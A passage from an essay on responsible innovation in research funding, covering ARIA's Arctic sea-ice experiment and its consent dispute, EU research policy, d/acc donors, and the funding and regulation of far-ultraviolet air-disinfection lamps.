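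In spring 2025 ARIA, the British agency that Clifford chaired, returned to climate cooling with far more money, announcing 22 projects in a £56.8 million programme. ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) called this the largest disclosed public funding for climate cooling so far. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) describes some of the work, including drones that Watson's team is developing to study volcanic eruptions.

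Five of the projects include outdoor experiments. Two spray seawater to make clouds more reflective, one gives fog an electric charge, one exposes mineral dust, held in a container, to the stratosphere, and one thickens sea ice. According to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, the experiments' effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. As of August 2026, ARIA had not chosen any British sites. It planned to charge a patch of fog the size of a football field in winter 2027, if approved, and to begin spraying seawater in Britain no earlier than 2028.

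ARIA seems to have learned from SPICE's trouble with the patent. Every team has signed a pledge to publish its data and let anyone use its patents for research for free. The pledge covers only research, so it may not stop a team from charging a customer who wants to use its patents to cool the climate.

The climate scientists Michael Mann and Raymond Pierrehumbert called the programme a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions. Symes, who directs it, agrees that cutting emissions is the only lasting solution. But he thinks if nobody does public research, somebody may one day use these technologies without good evidence or proper scrutiny. This is a strong argument for computer modelling, but a weaker one for outdoor work by teams that hope to see the technology used.

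The sea-ice project went first. In winter its teams drill through the ice and pump seawater onto the surface, where it freezes. They hope the thicker ice will last longer into the summer. The University of Cambridge leads the project, and two specialist groups, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, do the work in Nunavut, in northern Canada.

Real Ice had already tested the method at one of the two sites, Cambridge Bay, in early 2024 and again the following winter, according to its *Community Engagement and Permitting*. The Narwhal reported that the hamlet's roughly 1,800 residents, most of them Inuit, largely supported the project. The teams also obtained formal consent there and in Qikiqtarjuaq, the other site.

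Stilgoe and six others signed the letter about the project from ARIA's oversight committee. In December 2025 they recommended approving the experiment if it complied with the law and the teams kept working with the two communities. They also wanted ARIA to seek consent from the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit in several countries, and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit in Canada. They wrote that ARIA could consider postponing the work if these organizations had not agreed by the planned start date.

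The committee's reason was that the participants wanted to do much more than run a small test. Real Ice's mission is to "prove and scale" ways of preserving Arctic ice. The Cambridge centre involved is looking for climate projects that could be "rolled out at scale within the next 5-10 years". Thickening ice over a large area would affect many people who don't live in either community. In 2017, American scientists estimated that covering a tenth of the Arctic Ocean would take about ten million wind-powered pumps.

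ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, replied nine days later in a letter, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (ARIA, 2025). He approved the funding and accepted the two communities' consent as sufficient. He told his staff to do their very best to consult the two larger bodies before the experiments began, and to work towards their consent "over time". Real Ice was due to start in mid-January, about four weeks later, with Christmas in between. When ARIA announced the decision, *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)* (Symes, 2026) reported the local communities' consent but didn't mention either of the larger bodies.

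Gur's decision is defensible if you look only at the test. The test covers at most a square kilometre, the people who live beside it agreed, and the ice melts anyway. In reply to a request for environmental information, ARIA also said that a Canadian law firm had concluded the project had all the permits it needed for 2026. But residents of Cambridge Bay can't consent on behalf of Inuit in Greenland, and a promise to build consent over time assumes that the answer will eventually be yes. A technology is also harder to refuse after its first trial has gone well. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security* quotes a warning from the Inuit Circumpolar Council that in the rush for solutions, "exploitative colonial dynamics will be reproduced".

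ARIA responds to such worries by saying that it funds neither the deployment of these technologies nor research to facilitate it. This is hard to reconcile with the project's plans. On a poster about its aims, the Centre for Climate Repair (2025) promises to address "the scalability of developed technologies". Mongabay's *In the Canadian Arctic an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice* (2026) reports that early results looked encouraging by July 2026 and that Real Ice hoped to expand if the method proved viable and safe. Pare (2026), in *First experiment to thicken Arctic ice with seawater shows promise*, still considered it very uncertain whether the method could work on a useful scale.

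The distinction between research and deployment also caused trouble in *Who decides?* (November 2026), a study ARIA funded and published. It describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors arguing about particles in the stratosphere. The participants failed to agree on a system of rules in any of them. Some of the "governments" exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. This finding makes ARIA's own position harder to defend, and ARIA deserves credit for publishing it.

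ARIA has also been more open than SPICE's funders or most private funders. Its *Programme oversight + governance* commits the agency to publishing the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply before an experiment begins, and to explaining any difference between them. Committee members may criticise the decision in public. The committee could not make Gur wait, but outsiders can see exactly where he and the committee disagreed about consent.

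The table puts the five questions to the three British cases.

| | Nanotechnology call | SPICE balloon | ARIA's sea-ice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | EPSRC, after hearing from researchers and the public | The research councils | ARIA |
| Who allocates the money? | EPSRC | The research councils, on a panel's advice | ARIA's chief executive, on a committee's advice |
| Who is affected and can object? | Patients, a few of whom may have been among the participants | Potentially everyone, mainly through campaigns | Two communities, which can withdraw consent, and other Inuit, who can only advise |
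| Can the choice be reversed? | The next call can have other priorities | The team cancelled before the flight | The ice melts, but the precedent remains |
| Who answers for mistakes? | EPSRC, to ministers and Parliament | The councils, to ministers and Parliament | The chief executive, to Parliament |

### What happened in European research funding

The European Union tried to apply responsible innovation to research in general. Its interest grew partly out of mad cow disease and other food crises, which, according to *Why Responsible Innovation* (Von Schomberg, 2019), led Europe to change how it chose scientific advisers and made decisions about risk. In 2011 the European Commission announced that "responsible research and innovation" would be central to its research strategy, according to REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a record of the impact of Owen's research.

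The strategy became Horizon 2020, a programme worth nearly €80 billion that ran from 2014 to 2020. The Commission turned the idea into a list of topics that officials could manage more easily: public engagement, open access to results, gender equality, science education, ethics and, in some versions, governance. These aims are worthwhile, but researchers could make all their papers free to read and employ equal numbers of men and women without asking whether anyone wanted the technology. A dedicated programme, Science with and for Society, received about €460 million, roughly 0.6% of the Horizon 2020 budget.

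Horizon Europe, which followed in 2021, had no equivalent programme and largely dropped the label. It did keep some parts. For example, universities and other public bodies now need a gender equality plan to receive money, and open access is compulsory. It kept less of the part that would have given outsiders a say in the direction of research.

In a 2020 study of Horizon 2020 in *Science*, Peter Novitzky and colleagues concluded that responsible innovation had not become a normal part of the programme, despite the official commitment. People understood the idea in different ways, and applicants had few incentives to take it seriously. The MoRRI project developed 36 indicators to track progress across Europe. Most measured activities and conditions, such as the share of women among researchers, so they can't show whether responsible innovation changed any laboratory's choices.

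The evidence is more encouraging on a small scale. In a project led by the scholar Erik Fisher, young social scientists spent several weeks in laboratories in various countries, regularly asking the researchers why they made particular decisions. Some of the researchers changed their experiments or safety practices. But these changes were voluntary and mostly small, and the social scientists who asked the questions also reported the changes.

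### Paperwork, power and trade secrets

Many researchers suspect that responsible innovation only adds forms to fill in, and EPSRC's experience partly supports this view. In a later call for proposals on using nanotechnology to capture carbon dioxide, it asked applicants for a register of the wider risks of their work. Owen, who studied the results with Nicola Goldberg, found that most applicants concentrated on familiar dangers such as handling nanomaterials in the laboratory. A few did more, for instance by planning to discuss the work with the public. Such a form may work only if applicants can lose the grant for a weak answer.

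The political scientist Michiel van Oudheusden makes the deeper criticism that writers on responsible innovation pay too little attention to politics. They recommend discussion between scientists, companies and citizens, but the participants don't arrive as equals, and somebody has already decided whom to invite and what to discuss. The nanotechnology dialogue fits this description quite well. Stilgoe and colleagues could answer that they explicitly want people to ask who is in control. That is true, and it helps, but Gur could answer the question honestly and remain in control.

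The philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens doubt that the framework suits companies. A company often makes money because it knows something its rivals don't. If it tells outsiders enough for them to influence a design, it may lose that advantage. Its investors also bear the financial risk, so they will be reluctant to let people who bear none make decisions.

One reply is that companies already share control when they have to. A drug company shows its trial results to regulators because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and a public funder can attach conditions to its money. This works only while the company needs the permission or the money, and much of the most important work on AI takes place in companies rich enough to pay for their own research.

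Others complain that these questions discourage researchers and treat them like children. They can point to SPICE, whose proposed test involved only 150 litres of water, an amount that would rarely prompt questions about the future of the planet. But the panel was concerned about the much bigger system that the team hoped to learn how to build. It seems reasonable to ask researchers about their plans when those plans are the reason for the grant.

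### Differential technology development as a principle of responsibility

Sandbrink and colleagues think responsible innovation has a different gap, which is that people have mostly used it to shape one technology at a time, although some technologies reduce the dangers of others. They therefore propose differential technology development as a principle of responsible innovation.

Suppose a cheap machine for making DNA will go on sale in 2030, but reliable software to stop it from making dangerous viruses won't be ready until 2034. A funder looking only at the machine might ask its makers to consult the public and add a lock. A funder following Sandbrink and colleagues would also look at the four-year gap. The gap would close if the funder could speed up the software by three years and a regulator could delay the machine by one.

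They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology less harmful, as the software does here. Defensive technologies limit the damage, as a vaccine would if somebody made the virus anyway. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal. They add that developing such technologies can still be useful after a harmful one has spread, as with solar power.

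Sandbrink and colleagues make a persuasive case for looking at several technologies together. EPSRC could have run a perfect dialogue about theranostics and never learned that a different field needed the money more urgently. But comparing technologies makes the political problem larger, because someone has to judge which dangers matter most, and delaying one technology and speeding up another affects the users of both. Sandbrink and colleagues seem to have become more cautious in describing the idea, since another version of the paper calls it "an innovation governance consideration" instead of a principle.

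As part of responsible innovation, the idea of choosing the order in which technologies are developed comes with duties to consult people and to change course. D/acc adopted this idea but has been much less consistent about the duties.

### Which of the four dimensions d/acc meets

D/acc does best at anticipation. Its supporters spend a lot of time imagining future pandemics, cyberattacks and dictatorships, and they worried about several of these before most governments did. But they are better at imagining attackers than the side effects of a defence, as Clifford's remark about a free lunch suggests.

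Buterin is unusually reflexive for a wealthy donor. He admits that his categories are imperfect, publishes objections to his own ideas and has criticised an industry he invests in. But these are personal virtues, and a fund's next director may not have them. ARIA's committee must examine the agency's plans, and its criticism is public. The nearest equivalent among d/acc's funders is probably Tallinn's practice of marking grants that some of his recommenders disown, but they all come from his own list.

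D/acc practice mostly omits inclusion. Balvi's panel of patients met the standard well, and Gitcoin let thousands of people influence grants, though mainly people who already used Ethereum. No comparable group of teachers or care-home residents has had a regular say in which defences d/acc's donors pay for. Any large donor could afford to remedy this with a public consultation like EPSRC's, which involved a few dozen people and eight meetings.

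The record on responsiveness is mixed. A private donor can change direction in an afternoon, while EPSRC needs committees and ARIA exchanges formal letters. But Stilgoe and colleagues meant that a funder should respond to other people's values and to new evidence. When Buterin loses confidence in prediction markets, he is responding to his own judgement, which may be very good, but a parent who dislikes a technology can't count on influencing him.

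### Who builds what the public asks for

Responsible innovation has its own weakness that d/acc might help fix. The participants in EPSRC's dialogue said they wanted technologies for prevention and early diagnosis. The council could invite scientists to work on these, but it could not make a company manufacture the result or persuade a hospital to buy it. D/acc has founders who want to start companies, investors who will pay for a factory, and communities that enjoy trying early versions, so it could turn more of what such participants ask for into things people can use.

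An open-source rule like Tallinn's also partly answers Blok and Lemmens. Open-source developers already disclose most of what a company would keep secret, so they lose little by showing a design to outsiders. A fund with such a rule could therefore invite nurses to comment on an early design without endangering anyone's business, though the nurses would still need the power to change something.

Still, public bodies can do more than this comparison suggests. ARIA can pay engineers to build things and also has an oversight committee, so a government that wants both doesn't need to rely on d/acc's donors. But those donors can start sooner and support work that ministers would find embarrassing.

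A d/acc fund could keep much of that speed and still adopt a stage gate like SPICE's. It could pay for a prototype immediately and hold back the much larger sum for installing the device in public buildings. An independent panel would release that money once the team had explained its plans, described the likely uses and found out what the people in those buildings thought. For pandemic defences, the fund would have to do most of this before an outbreak. The panel would also need the power, which ARIA's committee lacks, to withhold the money when the funder wants to go ahead.

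## One technology followed through: far-ultraviolet light for indoor air

An independent panel would be useful for devices such as lamps that disinfect air with far-ultraviolet light. Buterin counts them among d/acc's defensive technologies, donors have paid for much of the research, and a patient in a waiting room can't easily avoid a lamp on the ceiling. Donors, scientists, professional associations, government agencies and building managers each made part of the decision to develop the lamps and install them in such places.

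### How the light works

Ordinary germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 254 nanometres (nm), which destroys the genetic material of microbes. It can also injure people's skin and eyes, so engineers put these lamps inside air ducts or aim them at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of about 200 to 235 nm, and most far-UVC lamps emit at 222 nm. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that little of it gets past the outermost layer of healthy skin or the film of tears over the eye. Viruses are small enough for it to damage both their genes and the proteins they use to enter cells. *On the Use of Far-UVC Radiation for Disinfection* (Udovicic, Sperfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a dose of 1.2 to 1.7 millijoules of light per square centimetre of surface (mJ/cm²) inactivated 99.9% of two human coronaviruses.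 The spores of one common mould needed about 500 mJ/cm².

The light also works on a larger scale. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, it reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4%, as much as replacing all the air 184 times an hour, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*.

### Effects on infections, eyes and air

Whether the lamps prevent illness is much less certain. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes over six months. Ten carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in residents' own rooms as well. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% less frequent in the home with lamps only in common rooms, after adjustment for age. They were 31% less frequent in the home with more lamps, a difference that chance could explain.

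More light should not be less effective, so something else probably affected the result. The more successful home cleaned its common rooms every day, which only one in ten of the comparison homes did. The study was not randomized, and one of the paper's listed affiliations is UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

A randomised trial in Nova Scotia should provide better evidence. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* lists it as completed, but Kristensen and colleagues still described it as ongoing in June 2026. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports a randomised trial of conventional upper-room lamps in care homes. There were 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference too small to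 show a benefit. A secondary analysis of the whole period found 0.32 fewer infections a week. Shoubridge and Rogers have since used the trial to argue for the technology in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026).

Experts disagree about safety, partly because they ask different questions. The review *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* concludes that current evidence supports using the lamps within existing guidelines. The German Commission on Radiological Protection's *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (December 2023) asked whether the evidence ruled out harm to the public, and concluded that it did not. The commission was particularly concerned about children, older people with thin skin, and people with skin or eye diseases. Udovicic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in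 May 2026, but they had helped to prepare the commission's recommendation, so their conclusion isn't independent.

The light also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which reacts with cleaning products and the oils on people's skin. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* found 11 times as much ozone under far-UVC as under incandescent bulbs in a simulated kitchen. In simulated classrooms, the by-products reached 5.3 parts per billion, compared with 0.08 under 254 nm lamps. A room with far-UVC lamps may therefore also need good ventilation.

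### Who paid for the research

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, made an important early decision in June 2022, when it recommended $3.2 million over three years for far-UVC research led by David Brenner at Columbia University (Good Ventures, *Columbia University — Far-UVC Sterilization Research*). In November it gave $60,000 for a meeting of experts (Open Philanthropy, *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event*).

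A larger meeting followed, funded with $165,000 in February 2023 so that several dozen experts could "create and promote a research agenda", according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2023)*. The hosts were the biologist Kevin Esvelt and David Sliney, whose work in the 1970s had helped to shape the exposure limits for ultraviolet light. Sliney was a sensible choice of expert, but the record mentions no patients, teachers or care-home residents among those invited.

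Buterin's fund, Balvi, gave $9.4 million for research on germicidal ultraviolet light, according to the University of Maryland's *Record-Breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection*. The UConn Foundation's *UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative, Funded Through Cryptocurrency, Works to Protect Schools* reports that Balvi also gave $300,000 for work on air in schools, including work on filters, an alternative to ultraviolet light.

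Blueprint Biosecurity, a charity that also received general support from Open Philanthropy, took on much of the planning. In March 2025 it published a research plan and invited public comments for a month. In October it announced about $1 million for two teams to test far-UVC on the droplets people breathe out, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). The test is useful because protein-rich fluids can shield microbes from the light.

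The *Works in Progress* article, written by a member of Blueprint's staff, explains that companies hadn't paid for large trials because if one manufacturer proved that the lamps worked, its competitors could use the same evidence to sell theirs. Small companies have still attracted donors. Gurevich (2025) raised $50,000 for *make and sell far-UVC lamps for air disinfection* on Manifund, a site where anyone can offer money to a project.

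Public funders also contributed. In June 2023 Research Nova Scotia (2023) announced a further $1.1 million for the Nova Scotia trial, whose researchers turned down industry support. By June 2026 the American government was spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). That was four years after the Columbia grant, so donors had a head start in choosing what to study.

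### Why this light and not filters

Far-UVC attracted donors because it works on many microbes, including unknown ones, and people don't have to remember to do anything. It may also clean the air much faster than the alternatives. Founders Pledge's *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction*, a report for donors, cites estimates that American buildings typically replace their air once or twice an hour, and that far-UVC could achieve the equivalent of more than 100 replacements an hour.

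Suppose an infected person releases virus at a steady rate into a well-mixed room, and only air changes remove it. The amount of virus in the air is then inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. Going from 2 air changes an hour to the 5 that American health authorities recommend, which good filters can often achieve, would reduce the virus in the air by 60%. Going from 2 to 100 would reduce it by 98%.

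Whether the extra 38 percentage points are worth the uncertainty depends partly on what you are trying to prevent. They could be vital in a pandemic of an extremely infectious virus, which is what donors like Longview Philanthropy worry about most. A school that mainly wants fewer days lost to flu might prefer the filters, which don't expose pupils to ultraviolet light. The donors' priority is reasonable, but it is a judgement about values as well as engineering.

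In late 2023 Founders Pledge also warned against "over-hyping" far-UVC. It recommended "wavelength-agnostic" advocacy, partly to avoid locking in an inferior technology, though this would still be advocacy for ultraviolet light. It thought that adopting the lamps slightly sooner wasn't worth a loss of safety or public trust. Its report drew on interviews with people working on the lamps, including Brenner, which makes its caution more impressive.

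### Who sets the limits

In 2022 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) raised its recommended eye limit for 222 nm light from 23 to 160 mJ/cm² over eight hours, and its skin limit to 479. Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, note that an American lighting standard adopted the new values. A lamp that delivers 23 mJ/cm² evenly over eight hours takes about 25 to 35 minutes to inactivate 99.9% of airborne coronaviruses. At 160 mJ/cm², it takes about four to five minutes.

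Despite its name, ACGIH isn't part of the government. It describes itself in its *TLV/BEI Position Statement* as a private corporation and "not a standards-setting body", and says in its *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* that it doesn't develop its limits for use as legal standards. Its scientific committees review published research. In *Expanding the focus of UVC light as an infection prevention tool*, Kaidzu and Tanito say they think their animal experiments may have played a critical role in the revision, which they describe as the first in 50 years.

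Donors want to help fill the remaining gaps. Longview Philanthropy funded studies of eye irritation and air quality through Blueprint, partly to learn "what regulatory limits make sense". It wants the highest limits that are safe. The studies could also support a stricter limit, so funding them isn't simply lobbying. But a public rule may later depend partly on evidence about questions a donor chose.

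Elected institutions have more control in Europe. A 2006 European Union directive gives workers legal protection based on the older limit of about 23 mJ/cm², set by ICNIRP, an international scientific commission. The directive doesn't cover members of the public such as pupils and hospital visitors, so the German commission recommended a law that would protect the public at least as well as employees, with extra protection for vulnerable groups. ICNIRP (2025) has begun to review the long-term effects of ultraviolet light on skin and eyes.

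### Who approves a lamp and who installs it

In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a far-UVC lamp without first showing a federal agency that it works. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats germicidal lamps as pest-control "devices", a category that also includes bug zappers. EPA's *Pesticide Devices* (updated October 2025) says these need no review before sale, although the agency can act against false or misleading labels. Some states require manufacturers to register devices and submit evidence that they work. The Food and Drug Administration gets involved when a manufacturer makes medical claims, according to Infection Control Today (2026).

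Building standards mostly set targets for clean air and leave the choice of equipment open. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols that lets a building reach its target through ventilation, filters or other air treatment. Such a standard becomes compulsory only if a government adopts it or a contract requires it. *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommends both filters and germicidal ultraviolet light. Whoever runs the building usually makes the final choice of equipment.

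In the Nova Scotia trial, that meant the care homes' administrators. From October 2021 the researchers put ultraviolet lamps, or identical-looking lamps that gave off no ultraviolet, in hallways, living rooms and dining rooms, and left them on day and night. Residents could refuse to let the researchers collect most of their data, but they could avoid the light only by staying out of the rooms where they ate and met other people. A research ethics board approved this because it judged the risk minimal and letting individuals refuse infeasible. In December 2022, after ACGIH had raised its limits, the board approved a second phase with stronger lamps.

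The researchers did more to involve residents than most building owners would. They interviewed people beforehand, tested whether the lamps were acceptable in each home, and sent monthly newsletters with surveys. They kept the lamps out of bedrooms, partly for safety and privacy. But a resident with dementia may not have understood a newsletter, and a resident who understood it could still be outvoted or ignored.

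A publicly funded French trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps gives residents more power. The trial can stop in a home if the home's management or "a substantial number" of residents formally object (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*). One resident can't stop it alone, but a collective rule suits a technology that treats everyone in the room at once. In the Danish trial, refusal was easier in private rooms, where three residents went without a lamp because of discomfort or lack of space.

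Engineers can avoid some of the problem. *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces* describes lamps that switch off when they detect somebody. These can disinfect an empty bedroom, but they can't clean the air between two people talking.

The table applies the five questions to the whole chain.

| | Research | Exposure limits | Sale in the United States | Installation |
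|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Mainly donors and invited experts | Scientific bodies, with binding rules for workers in Europe | Congress, federal agencies and some states | Standards bodies, governments and building owners |
| Who allocates the money? | Donors and some public funders | Donors and public bodies, through the studies they fund | Manufacturers and their backers | Building owners |
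| Who is affected and can object? | Future occupants, who could comment on Blueprint's plan | Anyone under a lamp, mostly through experts | Buyers, who can report misleading labels | Occupants, who can complain or leave if they are able to |
| Can the choice be reversed? | Grants can change, but the evidence will still favour what donors studied | Yes, though slowly | Agencies can act after a lamp is on sale | The owner can switch the lamps off |
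| Who answers for mistakes? | Donors, through their reputations | Scientists, to their peers; European legislators, to voters | Manufacturers, to agencies and courts | Owners, to regulators and courts |

### Whether later regulation cures an earlier private choice

A defender of the donors can argue that the public needs control only over whether the lamps are installed. A grant to Columbia did not expose any schoolchildren to the light. It produced knowledge that regulators could use or ignore, and the German commission showed that public experts were willing to reach an inconvenient conclusion. The donors also funded research into eye irritation and ozone, and its findings could have ended the project. If they had waited for a public mandate, the lamps might still be confined to laboratories when the next pandemic arrived.

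This defence is persuasive about building the technology and fairly persuasive about subsidising it. But it relies on somebody having the power to refuse deployment, and for far-UVC that power is patchy. An American school can buy lamps that no federal agency has reviewed and run them at limits written by an association that says it doesn't write legal standards. Liability for injuries gives the school a good reason to be careful, but a lawsuit comes after the injury, and pupils can't easily refuse exposure beforehand.

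Better regulation could fix this without changing the original grants. A legislature could require independent safety tests before sale, set a binding exposure limit for the public, and make schools consult parents. It would then be hard to argue that the donors had imposed the lamps on anyone.

But even an excellent regulator asks whether a lamp is safe enough, and perhaps whether it works, and doesn't normally ask whether the same money would have prevented more illness if spent on filters, better ventilation or sick pay. The donors answered that broader question when they chose to fund lamps. If they pay for large trials of lamps and nobody pays for comparable trials of the alternatives, a careful hospital may choose lamps because they have the best evidence, and the donors will largely have decided the outcome.

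Regulators can therefore authorise exposure to the light, but not the order in which people investigated the options. That order matters less while the other options remain open. Filters are already on sale, nobody has a monopoly on them, and the American government is now funding clean air more broadly, so the donors' choice has ruled out little. The objection would be stronger if schools had started rebuilding their ceilings around one kind of lamp. A public authority could answer most of the objection by comparing the lamps with filters and ventilation before paying to install the lamps widely.

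### Where another procedure could have made a difference

There is no sign that anyone has used these procedures to choose between far-UVC and its alternatives, so what follows is reasoning rather than a record of events.

A citizens' panel would probably have been most useful in early 2023, before the experts met to write their research agenda. Paying sixteen citizens $500 each, as in Snohomish County, would have cost $8,000, or about 5% of the $165,000 budget, though recruiting and briefing them would have cost more. Its members couldn't have calculated a safe dose, but care-home residents and parents might have asked why the agenda was about a lamp rather than clean air, and requested a trial in which some homes received lamps and others received filters. Before the researchers settled the design, panel members could also have said what kind of refusal they would want.

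A quadratic funding round would have suited a smaller step, such as choosing which school projects to try. Suppose 400 teachers each gave $5 to a filter project, and four technology enthusiasts each gave $500 to a lamp project. Both would raise $2,000, but the filter project would receive about 99% of the matching pool. The result would have given donors some evidence of what teachers wanted. But the round couldn't have paid for a trial on the scale of the Columbia grant, and the number of donors wouldn't have shown whether the lamps harmed children's eyes.

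A legislature's assessment could have made the most difference in 2022, when ACGIH raised its limits. An office like the old Office of Technology Assessment could have compared lamps, filters and ventilation, pointed out that federal law required no review before sale, and given Congress several options. If it had taken the usual two years, its report would have appeared in 2024, in time to influence how the government spent its $150 million. It would have had no results from a randomised trial of far-UVC, though, and might well have recommended funding one.
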